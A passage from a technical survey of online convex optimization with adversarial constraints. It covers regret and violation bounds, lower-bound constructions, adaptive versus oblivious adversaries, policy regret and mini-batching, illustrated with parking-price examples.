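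The algorithm also has to know T in advance to set λ. *Optimal Anytime Algorithms for Online Convex Optimization with Adversarial Constraints* (Sarkar and Sinha, 2025) points out that the algorithm's violation bound is of order √T log T even after a few rounds. In a game of a million rounds, the theorem guarantees only that violation is below 60,800 after the first 100 rounds, although it cannot exceed 100 by then.

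The usual remedy is to guess T and restart with a doubled guess whenever the game runs longer than the guess, but each restart discards what the learner has learned. Sarkar and Sinha instead shrink λ as the game goes on. A smaller λ would lower the penalty on past violations and break the proof, so they enlarge the running total each round by just enough to compensate. This gives an anytime bound, meaning that after every round t, regret is of order √t and violation is of order √t up to logarithmic factors. But the constants in the proof are large, and for G = D = 1 the violation bound drops below t only after about four million rounds.

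### Projecting onto the constraints seen so far

In the example with x ≤ 1/2, the learner sees the whole constraint after one round and still breaks it thousands of times. The algorithm in *O(√T) Static Regret and Instance Dependent Constraint Violation* (Vaze and Sinha, 2025) avoids this because it stores the constraints it has seen. Let S_t be the set of actions that satisfy every constraint seen up to round t. The algorithm takes an ordinary gradient step on the loss and then projects the result onto S_t. In the example, it breaks the constraint at most once.

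Regret stays of order √T because the benchmark belongs to every S_t and projection never moves the learner farther from it. The learner violates a constraint only when a new one excludes its current action, and the violation is then at most G times the distance from that action to the new set. The drawback is that projecting onto S_t may take a lot of computation.

The total violation depends on how often an opponent can cut off the learner's action and by how much. For some shapes, such as balls or boxes with sides along the axes, it stays below a constant however long the game lasts. *Breaking the O(√T) Cumulative Constraint Violation Barrier while Achieving O(√T) Static Regret* (Balasundaram, Mahendran and Vaze, 2026) showed that in two dimensions the total violation is at most 4GD·T^{1/3} for any shape. With G = D = 1, this bound is about 86 over 10,000 rounds and 400 over a million.

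The proof tracks the area and perimeter of S_t. Suppose a new constraint forces the learner to move a distance p. The line through the learner's new position, perpendicular to the move, crosses the old set in a segment of length w. The triangle with this segment as its base and the learner's old position as its apex was in the old set but is not in the new one, so the area falls by at least pw/2. The perimeter falls by at least √(p² + w²/4) − w/2.

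- If w is small compared with p, the perimeter falls by nearly p. The set has only so much perimeter to lose, so moves of this kind add up to at most a constant.
- If w is large, the perimeter falls by only about p²/w, but the area falls by at least pw/2. The product of the two is about p³/2.

Suppose there are n equal moves of the second kind. On average, each uses up at most about 1/n of the perimeter and 1/n of the area, so p³ is at most about 1/n² and p is at most about n^{−2/3}. The n moves then add up to at most about n^{1/3}, which is no more than T^{1/3} because n is at most T.

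In higher dimensions, the best bound for this algorithm is √T, which Dhruv Sarkar and Abhishek Sinha proved in 2026 using self-contracted curves. These are paths that never move away from a point they have yet to reach. A learner that only projects onto shrinking sets follows such a path, because each projection brings it closer to every point of the new set, including all its later positions. A self-contracted path in a bounded region has limited length, but the limit can increase very quickly with the number of dimensions d. *Nested Convex-Body Chasing for Online Optimization with Evolving Feasible Sets* (Sarkar and Chakrabartty, 2026) puts the factor at about d^{d/2}, which is 100,000 for ten dimensions.

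Sarkar and Chakrabartty reduce the factor to about √(d log d), or roughly 5 for ten dimensions. Their algorithm uses a chaser, a method for staying inside a shrinking set while moving as little as possible. The learner accepts the chaser's point in S_t if its cumulative loss stays within a set limit. Otherwise, the learner jumps to the point that minimizes past losses plus a quadratic term among the actions still allowed, and restarts the chaser. The learner plays the chosen point in the next round. Because that point satisfies all earlier constraints, violation is at most G times the distance the learner moves. Regret and violation are both of order √T, with no logarithmic factor in T, and both of order log T for strongly convex losses. However, the algorithm must solve these constrained minimization problems exactly.

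A learner can also accept more regret in exchange for less violation. *Beyond Õ(√T) Constraint Violation for Online Convex Optimization with Adversarial Constraints* (Sinha and Vaze, 2025) gives an algorithm with regret of order √T + T^β and violation of order T^{1−β}, up to logarithmic and dimension factors, where the designer chooses β between 0 and 1. With β = 3/4 and T = 10,000, T^β is 1,000 and T^{1−β} is 10.

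The table lists growth rates for games with convex losses, leaving out constants and dimension factors.

| Algorithm | Regret | Cumulative violation | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sinha and Vaze, exponential penalty | √T | √T log T | T known in advance |
| Sarkar and Sinha, changing penalty | √t at every t | √t at every t, up to logarithms | None beyond G and D |
| Vaze and Sinha, gradient plus projection, d = 2 | √T | T^{1/3} | Projection onto S_t |
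| The same algorithm, d ≥ 3 | √T | √T | Projection onto S_t |
| Sarkar and Chakrabartty, chasing | √T | √T | Exact minimization over S_t |
| Sinha and Vaze, trade-off | √T + T^β | T^{1−β}, up to logarithms | Extra computation or smooth functions |

### How much violation is unavoidable

Sinha and Vaze proved in 2024 that no learner can always keep both regret and violation below order √T if the number of dimensions, d, is at least the number of rounds, T. In their construction, each round restricts a coordinate that no earlier round has used. The coordinate can take values from 0 to 1/√d, and a coin toss decides whether it must lie in the bottom or top quarter of this range. The learner has to choose before it learns the result, and earlier rounds don't help it predict the toss. It therefore violates the constraint by at least 1/(8√d) on average, and its average loss is at least as large.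 Because each round restricts a different coordinate, one fixed action would have satisfied every constraint with zero loss. With d = T, regret and violation therefore each total at least √T/8 on average.

For 10,000 rounds in 10,000 dimensions, this lower bound on violation is 12.5, while the upper bound for the exponential penalty is 4,240. The construction also needs new coordinates, so if the dimension d is fixed, it stops after d rounds and the bound stays of order √d however long the game lasts. Balasundaram and colleagues use half the coordinates for this construction and half for the standard lower bound on regret, which together give lower bounds of order √T on regret and √d on violation.

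For a fixed dimension of three or more, the known bounds therefore allow the violation of a learner with √T regret to be anything from a constant to √T. Sinha and Vaze show that if the losses did not matter, the learner could keep violation of order √(d log d) for the whole game by moving to a suitable central point of S_t after each new constraint. But reducing the losses can repeatedly bring the learner back to the edge of the set, where the next constraint can exclude its current point.

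*Lower Bound on the Cumulative Constraint Violation for the OGD+Projection algorithm* (Balasundaram, Mahendran and Vaze, July 2026) uses this effect to prove that violation under gradient descent plus projection can reach order T^{(d−1)/(2d)}, where d is the dimension. The exponent is 1/4 in two dimensions, 1/3 in three and 0.45 in ten, and it approaches 1/2 as d grows.

In two dimensions, the construction starts with a disc and marks about T^{1/4} points on each of about √T rings, each ring slightly smaller than the last. When the learner is at a marked point, a new constraint cuts off a thin slice containing that point but no other marked point. The losses then move the learner to the next point, and the opponent repeats the cut. Leaving out constants, a game of 10,000 rounds has 100 rings of 10 points each. The learner faces 1,000 cuts, each 1/200 of the disc's radius deep, so the total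 violation is 5G times the radius.

The three researchers conjectured in March that violation under gradient plus projection stays constant in two dimensions, but they disproved this in July. The violation actually grows at a rate between T^{1/4} and T^{1/3}. A different algorithm might still do better, because the July bound covers only gradient plus projection.

### Random constraints and noisy measurements

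When constraints vary at random, Yu and colleagues compare the learner with the best action that meets the constraint in expectation, so a single rare round no longer determines which actions the benchmark can use. Their algorithm has regret of order √T and long-term violation of order √T log T. It does not require Slater's condition, so these bounds have no factor of 1/δ.

A benchmark u that meets the constraint only in expectation breaks it in some rounds, so the step in Sinha and Vaze's proof that relies on feasibility no longer holds for each round. Yu and colleagues set the weight before the round's constraint is drawn. The extra term, the weight times g_t(u), therefore has an expected value of at most zero, because u meets the constraint in expectation. Their running total also counts safe rounds as negative, so it can fall, and the latest weight may not be the largest. They compensate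 by subtracting a small correction from the total in each round.

*Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear CMDPs* (Yu, Wei and Lee, 2026) extends the approach to a form of reinforcement learning in which actions also affect the situation the learner faces next. Over K episodes, regret and violation are both of order √K up to logarithmic factors, again without Slater's condition. The previous best rate was K^{3/4}.

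All these results assume the learner sees the constraint exactly. Aggarwal (2026), in *Constrained Online Learning with Noisy Constraint Values*, proves that measurement noise can make low regret and low cumulative violation incompatible. Suppose the learner picks x between 0 and 1 and the loss is −x. In one case, the constraint is always x ≤ 1/2, but each reading of its value is off by +1/2 or −1/2 at random. In the other, the readings are exact, but the limit on x is 0 or 1 at random each round. The readings have the same distribution in both cases, so the learner can't tell them apart. Playing 1/2 is best in the first case but breaks the constraint half the time in the second. Whatever the learner does over T rounds, either its expected regret in the first case or its expected violation in the second is at least T/6.

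A learner can still control a weaker measure, Aggarwal's "budget violation", which is the largest total overspend over any run of consecutive rounds. It equals the size of the battery or credit line needed to cover every shortfall. If g_t(x_t) alternates between −1 and +1, then after an even number of rounds T, long-term violation is 0, budget violation is 1, and cumulative violation is T/2. With noisy readings, Aggarwal's algorithm keeps budget violation to order √(T log T) and regret to order √T.

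### Constraints that change slowly

Every lower-bound construction above depends on constraints that the learner cannot predict from the past. If a constraint never changes, the learner can avoid violating it. The algorithm in *Constrained Online Convex Optimization with Polyak Feasibility Steps* (2025) satisfies a fixed constraint in every round with regret of order √T, using only the constraint's value and slope at the actions it plays.

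Between these extremes, suppose the constraint function changes by at most δ from one round to the next at every action. A simple learner takes a gradient step on the loss and projects onto the set of actions allowed under the latest constraint. Its next action satisfies g_t(x_{t+1}) ≤ 0, so

g_{t+1}(x_{t+1}) ≤ g_t(x_{t+1}) + δ ≤ δ.

The learner therefore never breaks a constraint by more than δ after the first round, and its total violation is at most GD + δT. If an allowed benchmark exists, it lies in every set the learner projects onto, so the proof for online gradient descent still gives regret of order √T.

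In the parking example, suppose demand at a price of zero changes by at most one point per quarter for reasons unrelated to the price. Then a price that would have kept the block 80% full last quarter leaves it at most 81% full this quarter. Unlike a bound on the total, this limits the violation in each quarter. It is useful even over a few years. But if δ stays constant as T grows, the bound on total violation is proportional to T.

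*Structure-Dependent Regret and Constraint Violation Bounds for Online Convex Optimization* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm that projects only onto the simple set X and, under Slater's condition, has regret of order √T + Tδ and violation of order √(Tδ) + Tδ. Like Sinha and Vaze's algorithm, it weights the constraint and adjusts the weight in response to past violations. When the constraint moves slowly, the weight can follow it without overshooting.

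With T = 10,000 and constants left out, the violation bound is about 1,030 for δ = 0.1, 110 for δ = 0.01 and 2 for δ = 0.0001. For δ = 0 the formula gives zero, so it must leave out a constant, because a learner with no known safe action may break the constraint in the first round. Liu and colleagues compare their bound with an older rate of T^{3/4} for arbitrary constraints, which it improves on when δ is below about T^{−1/4}, or 0.1 here. It improves on the √T rates now available only when δ is below about 1/√T, or 0.01.

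Their results for abrupt changes are less convincing. With K changes, the violation bound is of order √(KT), which is worse than Sinha and Vaze's bound of about √T log T once K exceeds about (log T)². They also state a matching lower bound for every K up to T/2, but it cannot hold for large K because it would make violation proportional to T on sequences where Sinha and Vaze's bound applies.

When constraints change slowly, a learner can avoid violations if it can choose actions that satisfy the latest constraint by a margin. If g_t(x) ≤ −δ, the action x still satisfies the next constraint as long as the constraint function changes by at most δ. Aggarwal credits Hamoud and colleagues (2025) with a zero-violation guarantee of this kind, which requires a strict margin.

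Kolev, Martius and Muehlebach (2023), in *Online Learning under Adversarial Nonlinear Constraints*, study constraints that change by order 1/t in round t. A running average changes this way, since one new observation among t moves it by only about 1/t. These changes can still add up to about log T over T rounds, so the constraint need not converge. They also require each new allowed set to be compatible with the linear approximations that the learner has built from the constraints it broke. Their algorithm breaks the constraint by at most a constant times 1/√t in round t, and its regret is of order √T against the best action allowed under the final constraint.

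## Constraints chosen in reaction to past play

An adaptive adversary chooses each round's loss and constraint after seeing what the learner has done so far. In the parking example, this is the official who tightens the occupancy limit after a run of low prices. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, describe such an opponent as preparing a list of rules before play begins. Each rule gives a loss that depends on the learner's whole sequence of actions. With constraints treated in the same way, round t brings

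f_t(x_1, ..., x_{t−1}, x) and g_t(x_1, ..., x_{t−1}, x),

where x is the action being scored and the other entries are the learner's past actions. The adversary is oblivious if the past actions never affect these values.

### What the opponent may see

An adaptive adversary knows the learner's algorithm and its past actions. If the learner uses EXP3, a standard randomized algorithm for bandit problems, the adversary can, for example, compute the probability that EXP3 will play each arm next and set that arm's loss equal to it.

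Definitions differ on whether the opponent also sees the current random draw. Immorlica and colleagues let the opponent use the arms already played but not the learner's random seed. If the opponent could see the draw, randomizing would be useless in a game with two separate actions, because the opponent could assign a loss of 1 to the action just drawn and 0 to the other. Over T rounds, the learner would lose T, while the better fixed action would lose at most T/2.

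Sinha and Vaze's algorithm works even against an opponent who sees the current action, because it doesn't randomize. When the set of actions is convex, a learner can charge $3 instead of tossing a coin to choose between $2 and $4.

Papers use these terms differently. *Partial Feedback Online Learning* (2026) uses "oblivious" for an opponent who reacts to the learner's past probabilities but does not see the learner's draws. In the usual terminology, that opponent is adaptive.

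### Three opponents from the theory of online algorithms

The older literature on online algorithms also distinguishes opponents by how they are scored. *On the Power of Randomization in Online Algorithms* (Ben-David, Borodin and colleagues, 1994) studies games in which an adversary issues requests and both sides must serve them at some cost. The competitive ratio here is the learner's cost divided by the adversary's.

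| Adversary | When it chooses requests | When it chooses its own answers |
|---|---|---|
| Oblivious | Before play | With the whole sequence known |
| Adaptive online | After seeing the learner's past answers | At once, before the learner answers |
| Adaptive offline | After seeing the learner's past answers | At the end, with the whole sequence known |

Paging shows how much it matters whether an adversary can react to past play. A computer has fast memory for K pages and must decide which page to remove when it needs another. No deterministic algorithm can guarantee a competitive ratio below K. Against an oblivious adversary, a randomized algorithm can achieve a ratio of 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/K, which is about 5.2 when K is 100.

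Randomizing does not improve the best possible competitive ratio against an adaptive offline adversary. Ben-David and colleagues prove this by treating the problem as a game in which either the adversary or the algorithm has a winning strategy. If the adversary has a strategy that forces every deterministic algorithm above the target ratio, the same strategy works against any random choice among them. Otherwise, some deterministic algorithm achieves the target ratio. They also show that if a randomized algorithm has ratio c against an adaptive online adversary, then some deterministic algorithm has ratio at most c².

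Static regret resembles the offline case because its benchmark is chosen after all the functions are known, but randomizing still helps to reduce regret. In the request games, a later request can make an earlier answer worse, whereas in online learning the opponent must fix each round's loss before seeing the learner's random draw. The benchmark is also weaker because it must use the same action in every round.

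### Why reaction adds nothing against a deterministic learner

Suppose parking demand on a block is always 105% of capacity at a price of zero and falls by 10 percentage points with each extra dollar. The official sets the occupancy limit at 80% in the first quarter. In each later quarter, the official sets it at 75% if the previous quarter's price was below $3 and at 80% otherwise. The city starts at $2 and raises the price by $1 after any quarter in which occupancy exceeded the limit.

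In the first quarter, the price is $2 and occupancy is 85%, above the 80% limit, so the city raises the price to $3. The official responds to the $2 price by lowering the limit to 75%, which occupancy at $3 just meets. The price then stays at $3 and the limit returns to 80%. An official who knew the city's rule could have written down the limits 80%, 75%, 80%, 80% and so on in advance, and the city would have charged the same prices.

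The same argument works for any deterministic learner. The learner's program fixes x_1, which determines the opponent's first reaction, which determines x_2, and so on to round T. The opponent can therefore simulate the whole game and list its reactions before play begins. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, 2012) concludes that the distinction between oblivious and adaptive adversaries matters only when the learner randomizes.

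For a deterministic algorithm, a regret or violation bound that holds for every fixed list of functions also holds when the functions are chosen in reaction to past play. This covers online gradient descent, the penalty algorithm of Sinha and Vaze, and the methods that project onto the constraints seen so far. The result applies only to scores computed from the recorded functions, so it does not show what would have happened at another price.

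### Fresh randomness and bad luck

Part of the argument still holds when a learner randomizes. Suppose the learner sees every loss function in full and computes its mixture for round t only from the earlier functions, ignoring its own draws. The loss functions then determine the sequence of mixtures, so a regret bound for the mixtures' average losses holds however the opponent reacts.

The remaining uncertainty comes from the learner's random draws. If losses lie between 0 and 1 and each draw is independent of the past, a standard inequality implies that, with 99% probability, the learner's total loss exceeds its expected total by at most √(T ln(100)/2), or about 152 over 10,000 rounds. A regret bound of order √T therefore stays of that order. *Computing Equilibrium beyond Unilateral Deviation* (2026) gives a high-probability result of this kind, and *Efficient Algorithms for Adversarial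 Contextual Learning* (2016) credits the general reduction to Hutter and Poland (2005).

A learner facing an adaptive adversary must draw fresh randomness each round. Suppose a learner with two actions adds a random offset to one action's past losses and plays whichever action has the lower total. If it draws the offset only once, the adversary can assign a loss of 1 to the learner's current choice each round until the learner switches. The switch reveals the offset closely enough for the adversary to predict every later choice and assign it a loss of 1. From then on the learner loses 1 a round, while the better fixed action loses about half as much. Against an oblivious adversary, the learner's expected loss is the same whether it redraws the offset each round or reuses it.

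With bandit feedback, the learner's mixtures depend on its own draws, so the simulation fails even for the averages. Researchers have to prove high-probability bounds directly. EXP3.P, a version of EXP3, has such a bound against an adaptive adversary, with regret of order √(KT) for K arms and T rounds, up to logarithmic factors.

### When the benchmark is random

If the opponent reacts to random draws, the loss functions are random, and so is the best fixed action. This gives two ways to average regret:

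expected regret = E[Σ f_t(x_t) − min_x Σ f_t(x)]

pseudo-regret = E[Σ f_t(x_t)] − min_x E[Σ f_t(x)].

Expected regret compares the learner with the best action in each run of the game. Pseudo-regret compares the learner with one action for all runs, so it is never larger than expected regret. For a fixed list of functions, the two are equal.

Suppose a learner chooses between actions A and B by tossing a fair coin in each of 101 rounds. The learner incurs no loss in the first round. In every later round, the opponent assigns a loss of 1 to the action the learner played in the first round and 0 to the other.

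| | First draw is A | First draw is B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learner's expected loss | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Loss of always playing A | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Loss of always playing B | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| Loss of the better action | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The pseudo-regret is 0 and the expected regret is 50. The learner ignored an action that had zero loss for 100 rounds, but pseudo-regret does not reflect this because that action differs between runs. An oblivious adversary would have to decide in advance which action to give high losses, and both measures would then be 50.

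A better learner would notice the free action, but Auer and Chiang (2016) proved in *An algorithm with nearly optimal pseudo-regret for both stochastic and adversarial bandits* that the gap between pseudo-regret and expected regret can be unavoidable. Their result applies to bandit learners whose regret grows only as log T when each arm's rewards are random with a fixed average. Such a learner can also keep its pseudo-regret close to √T against an adaptive adversary, but such an adversary can force its expected regret above T^a for any a < 1.

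In their proof, the first arm always gives a reward of 1/2 and the second gives 3/8 on average. A learner with such low regret must rarely try the second arm. The opponent picks a stretch in which those trials are especially rare and raises the second arm's average to 5/8. If the learner misses the change, the opponent leaves it in place, and the learner collects much less reward than the second arm would have given. If the learner starts to notice, the opponent restores the old average before the learner can benefit.

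Misses are uncommon, so the arm with reward 1/2 is still the best on average over all runs, and pseudo-regret stays low. Expected regret compares the learner with the best arm in each run, so it counts every miss.

### Where reaction makes learning harder

An opponent that can take back an opportunity also makes it harder to keep both static and dynamic regret low. Dynamic regret compares the learner with the best action in each round. In bandit problems with a fixed number of arms, the best possible rates are √T for static regret and √(ST) for dynamic regret when the losses change at most S − 1 times.

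Qian and Wei (2026) proved in *Achieving Optimal Static and Dynamic Regret Simultaneously in Bandits with Deterministic Losses* that no learner can achieve both optimal static regret and optimal dynamic regret against an adaptive adversary. The adversary can force a learner with static regret of order √T to have dynamic regret of order S√T. For T = 10,000 and S = 100, that is 10,000 instead of the optimal 1,000, ignoring constants. Against an oblivious adversary, their algorithm achieves both optimal rates up to logarithmic factors if it knows S and observes losses without noise.

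In this construction, one arm always has a loss of 1/2. The other usually has a loss of 1, but sometimes drops to 0. Each check that finds no drop adds an extra 1/2 to the learner's loss, but finding a drop saves 1/2 in every round that it lasts. An oblivious adversary cannot end the drop in response to the learner finding it, so the savings can make up for the checks. An adaptive adversary restores the loss to 1 as soon as the learner finds the drop, so the learner recovers almost none of the loss from searching.

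Requiring privacy creates a different separation between types of opponent. An algorithm is differentially private if changing one round's data can change the probability of any sequence of choices by at most a factor e^κ, apart from a small allowance. A smaller κ means stronger privacy. *Tracking the Best Expert Privately* (Asi, Raman and Saha, 2025) studies learners that see the losses of all N actions. Without privacy, the best rates are √(T log N) for static regret and √(ST log N) for dynamic regret, where the benchmark may switch actions at most S times, and both rates are the same against random, oblivious and adaptive opponents.

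When κ is at or below √(S/T), every private learner has dynamic regret proportional to T against some adaptive adversary. At κ = √(S/T), a private learner can keep its dynamic regret against an oblivious adversary to order (ST)^{2/3}, up to logarithmic factors, which is sublinear in T for fixed S. For T = 10,000 and S = 4, the threshold is 0.02. An earlier result gives a similar separation for static regret, with the threshold at 1/√T.

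### How reaction can remove every safe action

These separations concern losses, but constraints raise a further problem because the bounds on static regret assume that some fixed action is allowed in every round. If the adversary is adaptive, whether such an action exists can depend on what the learner does, whereas an oblivious adversary settles this in advance by fixing the list of constraints.

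Suppose a city council protects drivers from sudden changes by requiring each quarter's parking price to be within 50 cents of the last one. For quarters after the first, the constraint function is

g_t(x) = |x − x_{t−1}| − 0.5.

Any price would satisfy this rule if the city charged it throughout. But suppose the city starts at $3 and raises the price by 25 cents each quarter. It never breaks the rule, so its violation is zero. The constraint recorded in the second quarter allows prices from $2.50 to $3.50. After five increases the price is $4.25, and the next constraint allows $3.75 to $4.75. No single price satisfies both constraints, so no fixed price can serve as the benchmark, even though the council did not intend to trap the city.

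An opponent who wants to cause violations can do so in every round. Suppose the actions are the numbers from 0 to 1. If the learner plays 1/2 or less, the opponent requires an action of at least 3/4, and otherwise it requires an action of at most 1/4. The learner then breaks every constraint by at least 1/4. Over a million rounds, the total violation is at least 250,000, far above the limit of about 60,800 that the penalty algorithm guarantees when a common safe action exists.

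This attack would succeed even without reaction, since an opponent who chose between the two requirements by tossing coins in advance would cause at least as much violation on average. But when the opponent reacts, nobody can check the feasibility assumption from the opponent's rules alone, because the same rules may leave a safe action under one learner and none under another.

The assumption that a safe action exists is also harder to state when the learner plays at random, because the safe action can differ between runs. Suppose the learner picks its first action at random from two, and the opponent forbids that action and always allows the other. Each run then has a safe action, so expected regret can be measured against that run's safe action. But neither action is safe in every run, so pseudo-regret against an action that is always safe is undefined.

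Once no single action satisfies every constraint, the regret and violation bounds that assume such an action no longer apply. Methods that project onto the set of actions allowed in every round so far fail because that set is empty. The penalty algorithm can still run, but without its guarantees. Slater's condition also fails, so a share ρ/(1 + ρ) of the best reward is no longer guaranteed.

If the learner ignores losses, the quadratic-penalty algorithm of Sinha and Vaze can still limit its budget violation, the largest sum of constraint values over any run of consecutive rounds. If constraint values are scaled to be at most 1 in size and P is the lowest budget violation of any fixed action, the algorithm keeps its own budget violation to order P^{1/3}T^{2/3} + √T without knowing P. Ignoring constants, the bound is about 1,100 for P = 10 and T = 10,000. In the attack above, every fixed action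 can have a budget violation proportional to T, so the bound is also linear in T.

A designer can rule out the problem by including an action that no reaction can forbid, such as a transmitter's option to send nothing. In the parking example, suppose that demand at a price of zero never exceeds 160 and the law bars the official from setting a limit below 80%. A price of $8 is then always allowed, so the feasibility assumption holds whatever the city does. But the official may react in ways that leave $8 as the only price allowed in every quarter. Since $8 is also the highest price the city can charge, its static regret could then never be positive, and the city could not use the regret bound to judge how well it had set prices.

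## Policy regret, the comparison with what would have happened

When an opponent reacts, static regret can be zero for a learner that chose very badly. Arora, Dekel and Tewari trace this to the benchmark. The argument of Arora and colleagues has four steps:

1. Regret should measure how much the learner lost by not playing some other action, y.
2. If the learner had played y throughout, the opponent would have reacted to y. The loss in round t would then have been f_t(y, ..., y).
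3. Static regret instead uses f_t(x_1, ..., x_{t−1}, y). This is the loss of a learner that secretly plays y while the opponent keeps reacting to the original actions, which cannot happen.
4. A learner can therefore lower its static regret in two ways. It can reduce its own loss, or it can provoke the opponent into raising the loss of every other action.

Suppose every action has zero loss in the first round. In each later round, the opponent gives every action a loss of 1 if the learner played A in the previous round, and 0 if it played B. A learner that always plays A loses T − 1 over T rounds, while one that always plays B loses nothing. Yet the first learner's static regret is zero, because B would have had the same loss as A in each recorded round. Arora and colleagues say that such an algorithm is "merely learning how to make its competitors look bad".

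Policy regret corrects this by letting the opponent react to the benchmark as well:

policy regret = E[Σ f_t(x_1, ..., x_t)] − min_y Σ f_t(y, ..., y).

The expectation is over the learner's random draws. In the example, always playing A has a policy regret of T − 1. Against an oblivious adversary, policy regret equals standard regret because f_t(x_1, ..., x_{t−1}, y) and f_t(y, ..., y) both equal f_t(y).

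The opponent can be the environment a system works in. In *Where Should Learning Live?*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) study language-model systems that choose a configuration, consisting of a prompt and a set of model parameters, before each task. A coding agent may do this in a folder that keeps the code from earlier tasks. If one configuration breaks that code in the first task and every later task fails as a result, all configurations look equally bad in the record. Kim and colleagues prove that a system with two configurations can have zero static regret and a policy regret of T − 1.

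### When the two scores conflict

Low policy regret doesn't guarantee low static regret either. Arora, Dinitz and colleagues (2018), in *Policy Regret in Repeated Games*, prove that in some games no sequence of actions can do well on both. Their example has rewards that depend on the last two actions. Here is a version with two actions, A and B:

- If the learner played the same action in the last two rounds and repeats it, the reward is 0.5.
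- If it played the same action in the last two rounds and now switches, the reward is 0.9.
- If its last two actions differed, the reward is 0 whatever it does.

(The paper's summary of the proof gives 1 for switching, but then a learner that plays A, A, B, B and so on does well on both scores.)

A learner that always plays A earns 0.5 a round. Its policy regret is zero because no other action, played in every round, would earn more. But its static regret is 0.4 a round because B would have earned 0.9 in each recorded round. A learner that alternates between A and B earns nothing. Its static regret is zero because no action would have earned anything in the recorded rounds, but its policy regret is 0.5 a round because always playing A would have earned that much.

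The same conflict arises for every other sequence of actions. The learner earns 0.9 when it switches and then nothing for at least one round, whereas repeating the old action twice would have earned 1 in total. To have low policy regret, the learner must therefore switch rarely. It then earns about 0.5 a round, while one of the two actions would have earned at least 0.7 a round on the recorded rewards.

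### Why policy regret can be linear

Arora and colleagues prove that no learner can keep policy regret sublinear against every adaptive adversary. The adversary in their proof knows the learner's program, so it knows the learner's most likely first action. It sets every loss to 0 in the first round. If the learner plays its most likely action in that round, the adversary sets every loss to 1 in all later rounds. Otherwise, it keeps them at 0.

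The learner's expected loss is p(T − 1), and any other fixed action would have lost nothing, so its policy regret is p(T − 1). With k actions, p is at least 1/k, so policy regret over 10,000 rounds with ten actions is at least about 1,000. Static regret is zero because all actions have the same loss in every round.

Nothing the learner does after the first round makes any difference, even if it learns the opponent's rule perfectly.

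An opponent can also force linear policy regret on EXP3 without punishing a first action forever. Against the opponent described earlier, who sets each arm's loss equal to its probability, EXP3 ends up playing all the arms about equally often. With two arms, its loss is about 1/2 per round. If the player had instead chosen one arm throughout, the opponent's simulation of EXP3 would have given that arm less and less probability, so the total loss would have been sublinear. This doesn't contradict the known √T bounds for versions of EXP3 against adaptive adversaries, because those bounds are on static regret, as Cesa-Bianchi, Dekel and Shamir (2013) point out in *Online Learning with Switching Costs and Other Adaptive Adversaries*.

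### A first action that makes every constraint unsatisfiable

Arora and colleagues consider only losses. The following example for constraints is not from their paper, but it uses the same construction.

Suppose a learner has k actions, and every action is allowed in the first round. If the learner starts with its most likely first action, the opponent sets g_t(x) = 1 for every action x in every later round. Otherwise it sets g_t(x) = 0 for every x. The most likely first action has probability at least 1/k, so

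expected cumulative violation ≥ (T − 1)/k.

Any other first action would have led to no violation. With ten actions and 10,000 rounds, the expected violation is at least about 1,000. A deterministic learner always starts with the same action, so its violation is always T − 1. Deterministic learners include the gradient and projection algorithms that keep violation to about √T when a common safe action exists.

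Those bounds do not cover the runs in which the learner makes the bad choice, because those runs have no such action to use as the benchmark. Comparing the learner with the fixed action that has the lowest recorded violation would not help. Every action violates every later constraint by 1, so the learner's excess violation over that benchmark is zero.

In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) describe a similar "Heaven or Hell" problem in reinforcement learning. One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the learner can't tell which is which. They criticize scoring an agent only from the situation it has reached, because an agent in Hell then counts as successful. Their example is a self-driving car, which cannot make up for a crash by driving superbly later.

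One solution is to let the agent ask a mentor, who shows what to do before the agent acts. Regret then compares the agent with the mentor, and each faces the consequences of its own actions, as in policy regret. Both the regret and the number of questions are sublinear in the number of rounds T if the agent can apply what it learns in one situation to similar ones. However, when n numbers describe a situation, the regret bound grows as T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}. For n = 10 and a million rounds, this is more than half of T, even without constant factors.

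Help has to be available often at first. An earlier paper, *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024), multiplies the chances of avoiding catastrophe in each round instead of adding up losses. A 99.9% chance per round leaves only about a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 rounds. The paper proves that in general an algorithm must either ask a mentor for help constantly or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. An algorithm can do better only if the mentor's behaviour is simple enough to learn.

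Another option is to do nothing when a situation looks unfamiliar. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) studies this option for an agent that has no mentor and faces no limit on how bad a mistake can be. An agent that always acts in the first round can have infinite expected regret. Doing nothing helps only if it is safe, which it is not for a car on a motorway.

### Waiting for the opponent to forget

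The impossibility proof needs an adversary that remembers the learner's first action for the whole game. A memory-bounded adversary's choices depend only on the learner's current action and the m actions before it, so the first action stops affecting them after m more rounds. An adversary that adds a penalty whenever the learner changes actions is an example with m = 1.

With such an opponent, a learner can find out the losses another action would have led to. If the learner plays y for more than m rounds in a row, the opponent's choices from round m + 1 of that run depend only on y, so the losses from then on are the same as if the learner had played y from the start.

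Arora and colleagues use this in a method called mini-batching, which turns an algorithm with low static regret into one with low policy regret:

1. Divide the T rounds into batches of τ rounds, with τ greater than m.
2. At the start of each batch, ask the original algorithm for an action and play it for the whole batch.
3. At the end of the batch, give the algorithm the average loss as if it came from a single round.

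The original algorithm therefore plays a game of T/τ rounds. If its static regret over J rounds is at most R(J), its regret over the full game is at most τR(T/τ), because each of its rounds covers τ rounds of the full game.

This bound compares the learner with an action y swapped in for one batch at a time. At the start of a batch, the opponent may still be reacting to the previous batch, so the loss of y can differ from its loss under constant play. If losses lie between 0 and 1, these m rounds add at most m to the regret for each batch, or mT/τ in total. From then on, the two losses agree. Up to τ rounds may be left over at the end, which gives

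policy regret ≤ τR(T/τ) + mT/τ + τ.

If R(J) = C√J, the first term is C√(Tτ), which grows with the batch length τ because the algorithm has fewer chances to learn. The second term shrinks as batches get longer because the algorithm changes actions less often. With τ = T^{1/3}, both terms are of order T^{2/3}. For T = 1,000,000, each batch has 100 rounds, and the rate rises from √T = 1,000 to T^{2/3} = 10,000, ignoring constants.

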